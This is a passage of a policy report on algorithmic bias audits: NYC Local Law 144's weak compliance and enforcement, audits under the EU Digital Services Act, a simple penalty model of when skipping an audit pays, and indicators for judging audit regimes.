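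The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool. Nobody has to send the audit to the city, and the city keeps no public collection of audits. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although it might still lose a discrimination case under federal law. The drafters were relying on publicity to discourage people from applying to unfair employers and employers from using unfair software.

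The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers use the same software to score CVs. The first gives the score a weight of 50%, the interview 30% and references 20%, so it needs an audit. The second gives the score 35%, the interview 40% and references 25%, so it doesn't. A rejected applicant would have no way of knowing whether the employer needed an audit.

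Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, analysed the 46 comments the city received on the final version of its rules. Civil society groups warned that employers could use the phrase "substantially assist" to declare themselves exempt, and wanted it deleted. The city kept the phrase, as industry groups wanted.

### Why a missing report may not be a violation

Wright and colleagues (2024) counted the 18 reports for *Null Compliance*. They recruited 155 Cornell University students to search employers' websites as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice to candidates. The other four reports came from employers with no New York vacancies at the time.

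The researchers use the term "null compliance" when nobody outside a company can tell whether it has broken the law. An employer without a published report might lawfully use no hiring software. It might have decided that the law does not cover its software, which is lawful if the decision is correct. Or it might never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit it prefers to keep private. An investigator would need to see how the employer uses the software's scores to tell these cases apart.

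The researchers also had the consumer group Consumer Reports email the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

Nobody can calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers the law covers. If 20 of the 267 employers with New York jobs used covered tools, the 14 reports would mean that 70% had complied. If 200 did, the figure would be 7%.

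The study took place only about four months after the law took effect, and it mostly covered employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. But a much longer search also found few reports. For *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), six researchers spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports, which covered 116 audits and about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

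### What the published audits leave out

Wright and colleagues report that several auditors said clients with covered tools had paid for audits and then declined to post the results. Another employer took down a report that showed impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool. Lawyers could reasonably advise a client to keep a bad audit private, because the city's penalty for one continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.7 could help someone bring a much larger discrimination claim.

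If employers mostly publish favourable audits, the published results will make the tools look better than they are. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate that rule.

Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits in their larger collection had at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts with the earlier finding less than it appears to, because it counts audits rather than individual ratios. The earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each, and if each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of such reports would contain at least one.

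Missing data may hide further problems. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and had to leave them out. Suppose 100 applicants say they are Black and 50 of them pass, the same rate as for white applicants, so the impact ratio is 1. Another 50 applicants don't state their race. If all 50 were Black, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 if they all failed (50 of 150 Black applicants passing) to 1.33 if they all passed (100 of 150).

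The researchers calculated this range for every ratio where they had the numbers, and in 70% of cases the lowest possible value was below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the rest, the figure fell to 28%, which still leaves many favourable results uncertain.

Auditors also have a lot of freedom in choosing data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that an auditor may leave out particular periods as long as it discloses this. One of the 16 people whom Groves and colleagues interviewed said a dishonest auditor "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". When an employer has too little data of its own, the auditor may use test data. One audit in the Gerchick collection used applicant scores from a random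 number generator, which could test the auditor's arithmetic but not how the hiring tool treated anyone.

Some of these faults come from the law's design. Employers have to get the audit, but vendors usually hold the data, and the law doesn't require them to share it. Groves and colleagues heard of vendors refusing to cooperate and of confidentiality agreements that blocked access. They also found employers using another of their departments as the "independent" auditor, which a clearer definition of the term would have prevented.

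### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who checks how public bodies perform, published a review of the first two years of enforcement. Hoodline (2026) reports that the department had received only two complaints about hiring tools.

The low number may partly reflect how hard it was to complain. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes one case in which the helpline told the caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

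The department had also checked 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies had published the results. A full investigation might have cleared some of the companies. A plausible reason for the large gap is that the department had limited technical expertise, as it admitted, and made little use of the city technology office that was supposed to help (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*).

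The choice of companies was an even bigger weakness. The department took all 32 from lists of employers with published audits, which researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. These companies had at least tried to comply. The lists left out employers that used a covered tool but published no audit, so the department was unlikely to find the most serious violations.

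The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, consult technical experts and monitor whether employers repeat their audits each year. But it declined to find out why so few people complain, to set up a way of finding violators without a complaint, or to investigate all of the potential violations in the review. The steps it declined matter more than most of those it accepted, because there were only two complaints in two years and handling them better would change very little.

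Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. But their account of the main findings matches the two law firms' accounts.

Enforcement may now become stricter. The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department also has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. But the department must divide its attention between hiring software and pricing, subscriptions and customer service. A sharp rise in the number of published audits would be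 better evidence of change than public statements about enforcement.

### Audits of large online platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires every online platform and search engine that the Commission has designated as "very large" to pay for a yearly outside audit. The designation generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditor must judge, with "a reasonable level of assurance", whether the platform complies with all its obligations under the Act, as *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains. Because the list of designated platforms is public, anyone can see whether a report is missing.

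The first round of reports appeared in late 2024. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reports that EY audited Facebook and Instagram and KPMG audited TikTok. The references in *Doing Audits Right* (2025) also include EY reports on Pinterest and Google Search. For New York's audits, the most common auditors in the Gerchick collection were Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, all much smaller and more specialised than EY or KPMG. A large accounting firm has long experience of checking records and controls, but if it interprets a vague rule too generously, it may repeat the mistake at several competing platforms.

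Each report ends in one of three opinions, "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The clause that sets out these opinions, reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), also requires any opinion other than "positive" to come with recommended measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to explain how it will carry out the measures or justify not doing so. New York has no similar requirement, so an employer there can publish the same poor result every year without promising to improve.

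The overall opinion is a crude measure. If an auditor checks 30 duties and a single failure is enough for a negative opinion, a platform that fails one duty gets the same verdict as a platform that fails 20. Anyone comparing platforms or years should therefore count the failed duties and look for any on which the auditor gave no opinion. The Act allows an auditor to give no opinion if it explains why, and the explanation may reveal more than a favourable verdict would. For example, if the auditor reports that the platform did not supply the logs, the regulator knows to ask for them.

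Some of the duties are much easier to audit than others. Platforms that recommend content must offer users an option that isn't based on profiling, so an auditor can select that option and check whether the recommendations stop depending on the user's history. Platforms must also reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, but there the auditor must decide how much reduction is enough, and two competent firms could decide differently.

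Auditors also have to decide how much testing each duty needs. *Addressing the regulatory gap* describes draft Commission rules that would require auditors to consider three risks. Inherent risk is the chance that the platform would break a rule if it had no internal checks. Control risk is the chance that its internal checks would miss the breach, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor would miss it too. Accountants often multiply the three, so risks of 50%, 40% and 10% would give a 2% chance of an undetected breach.

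This calculation is accurate only if the auditor's estimates are. If the platform withholds the most revealing records, the real detection risk might be 50%, which would raise the chance of an undetected breach to 10%. The auditor would still report the same level of assurance, since it wouldn't know that records were missing.

### When skipping an audit pays

A company that cares only about money will compare the cost of an audit with the penalty it can expect for skipping one. Call the cost of the audit c, the penalty F, and the chance that the company is caught and has to pay p. Skipping the audit pays if

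p × F < c, or equivalently p < c/F.

Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If an audit costs $300,000, skipping it the first time saves money on average when the chance of the maximum fine is below 30%. If the audit costs $1 million, a first-time violator certain to receive the maximum fine would spend the same amount either way.

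| Cost of being caught | Break-even chance for a $300,000 audit | Break-even chance for a $1 million audit |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (first violation) | 30% | 100% |
| $3 million (later violation) | 10% | 33% |
| $21 million (first violation plus $20 million in lost profit) | 1.4% | 4.8% |

Higher fines for repeat violations also affect a company that plans ahead. Suppose a developer intends to skip its audit for n years, whatever happens, and has the same chance p each year of receiving the maximum fine. On average it will be fined n × p times. At $3 million each, that comes to 3np million dollars, but the first fine, if there is one, is $2 million cheaper. The chance of at least one fine is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected total in millions of dollars is

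3np − 2[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ].

Skipping a $1 million annual audit for five years saves $5 million. Expected fines match that saving when p is about 46%, compared with 100% for a single year. For a $300,000 audit, the break-even p falls from 30% to about 19%. Repeat penalties therefore strengthen the deterrent considerably, provided the state treats each missed year as a separate violation.

A company that skips an audit is less likely to pay a penalty than to be noticed. If outsiders have a 90% chance of noticing a missing audit, the Attorney General has a 50% chance of suing and the state has an 80% chance of winning, the chance of paying (p) is only 36%. That would be just enough to deter a company from skipping a $300,000 audit but far from enough for a $1 million one.

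In Illinois, it should be fairly easy to notice when a well-known developer has no audit, because the law requires each developer to publish a summary. A company that buys a bad audit will be harder to catch. A developer that chooses a shallow $300,000 audit over a thorough $1 million one saves $700,000. If there is a 5% chance that someone exposes the audit as inadequate and the state fines the developer $1 million, the expected fine is only $50,000. Most developers would probably find a shallow audit safer than no audit, so a regulator that only checks whether reports exist will miss the most tempting way to evade the law.

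In New York, the audit fee can be a small part of c. A $2,000 audit costs less than two days of the maximum penalty. But suppose publishing a bad result creates a 4% chance of losing a $5 million lawsuit, an expected loss of $200,000. The audit's expected cost to the employer is then $202,000, and the employer gains by hiding the audit unless the chance of a full year's maximum penalty is above 37%. Cheaper audits would hardly change this calculation.

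A Connecticut law that applies from October 2027 doesn't require bias audits, but it lets a court hearing a discrimination claim consider evidence that the employer tested for bias, Cunningham and Witt report. That makes a good result more valuable to an employer, but employers with bad results don't have to publish them and presumably won't.

Reputation and lost contracts can deter companies much more than fines, as the last row of the table shows. But they can also give a company a reason to avoid an audit. Suppose an honest $1 million audit has a 20% chance of finding a fault that would cost the developer $20 million in business. The expected loss is $4 million, which raises the expected cost of the audit to $5 million and the break-even chance from 4.8% to about 24%. Reputation therefore works best when customers think at least as badly of a missing audit as of a critical one.

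A customer can make the penalty for skipping an audit certain by asking for the audit report before signing a contract. A developer that skipped the audit then loses the contract without anyone having to catch it.

These calculations treat a company as a single person who cares only about money. Managers may comply because the law requires it, or may skip an audit even when the calculation favors it, because the cost comes out of this year's budget. The calculations are more useful for finding a penalty that is clearly too small than for predicting what any one company will do.

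### Signs that a regime is working

The six figures below are worth tracking together. No single figure can show whether an audit requirement is working, and a company or regulator that artificially improves one will often leave signs of this in another.

| Indicator | What to measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Audited companies as a share of all those the law covers | Companies that wrongly call themselves exempt disappear from the total |
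| Adverse findings | The share of audits that report a serious failure | Companies hide bad results, or auditors report trivial faults to look strict |
| Repairs | The share of recommended repairs that a company makes on time | Companies do the easy ones |
| Re-performance | How often a second auditor reaches the same result | Both auditors may use data that the company selected |
| Auditor turnover | How often companies change auditors | Compulsory rotation and auditor shopping both raise it |
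| Complaints | How many people complain, and how many cases the regulator resolves | People may not know they can complain |

A regulator could solve much of New York's coverage problem by requiring a one-page explanation from any employer that uses software to score candidates but thinks the law doesn't apply to it. The regulator could then check a sample of these employers, and could punish a false statement more easily than silence. Employers also need to keep publishing audits for as long as they use the tools. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023, though some employers may have stopped using the tools.

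Regulators should look more closely at an auditor that never reports a serious failure. One auditor in the Gerchick collection judged tools against several standards, and none of its published audits recorded a failure, even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. But a rise in adverse findings can be a good sign if auditors have become stricter, as happened when plants in Gujarat stopped choosing their own auditors. A regulator can check whether findings reflect the auditors' strictness or the quality of the systems by having someone repeat a random sample of audits.

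Counting repairs favours companies that have many small faults to fix. A developer that corrects 18 spelling mistakes in its safety policy but leaves two security holes open can report that it has carried out 90% of the recommendations. The auditor should rank the repairs by seriousness before the company starts work, and confirm afterwards that they solved the problems.

Repeat audits need fresh evidence. If a company removes unfavourable records before the first audit and gives the same file to a second auditor, the two audits will agree, but both will rest on incomplete records. Published results can also appear to confirm each other independently when they don't. Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures in reports from different employers, and think JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably posted results from some of the same analyses. This may be lawful, because the rules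 allow employers to pool data, but four matching reports that share analyses provide little more evidence than one.

For auditor turnover, the timing matters most. Suppose 18 of 100 companies change auditors in a year, including ten of the 20 that received critical reports. Half of the criticised companies would have switched, compared with 10% of the others. That difference would suggest auditor shopping, even though the overall rate seems unremarkable. Very low turnover also has risks. Almost all the repeat audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined used the same auditor as the year before, which could mean that the auditor knew the tool well or that the employer had found a lenient auditor.

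Complaints are the easiest of the six to misread. New York's department received two complaints and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, although most test calls from the Comptroller's staff had failed to reach it. A regulator should make its own test calls and expect complaints to rise after it advertises the complaint service.

Most of these measurements depend on having the audits in one place. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that companies send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them together and keep the old ones. In New York, some employers erased their previous audit by posting the new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy, so they had to drop it from their study.
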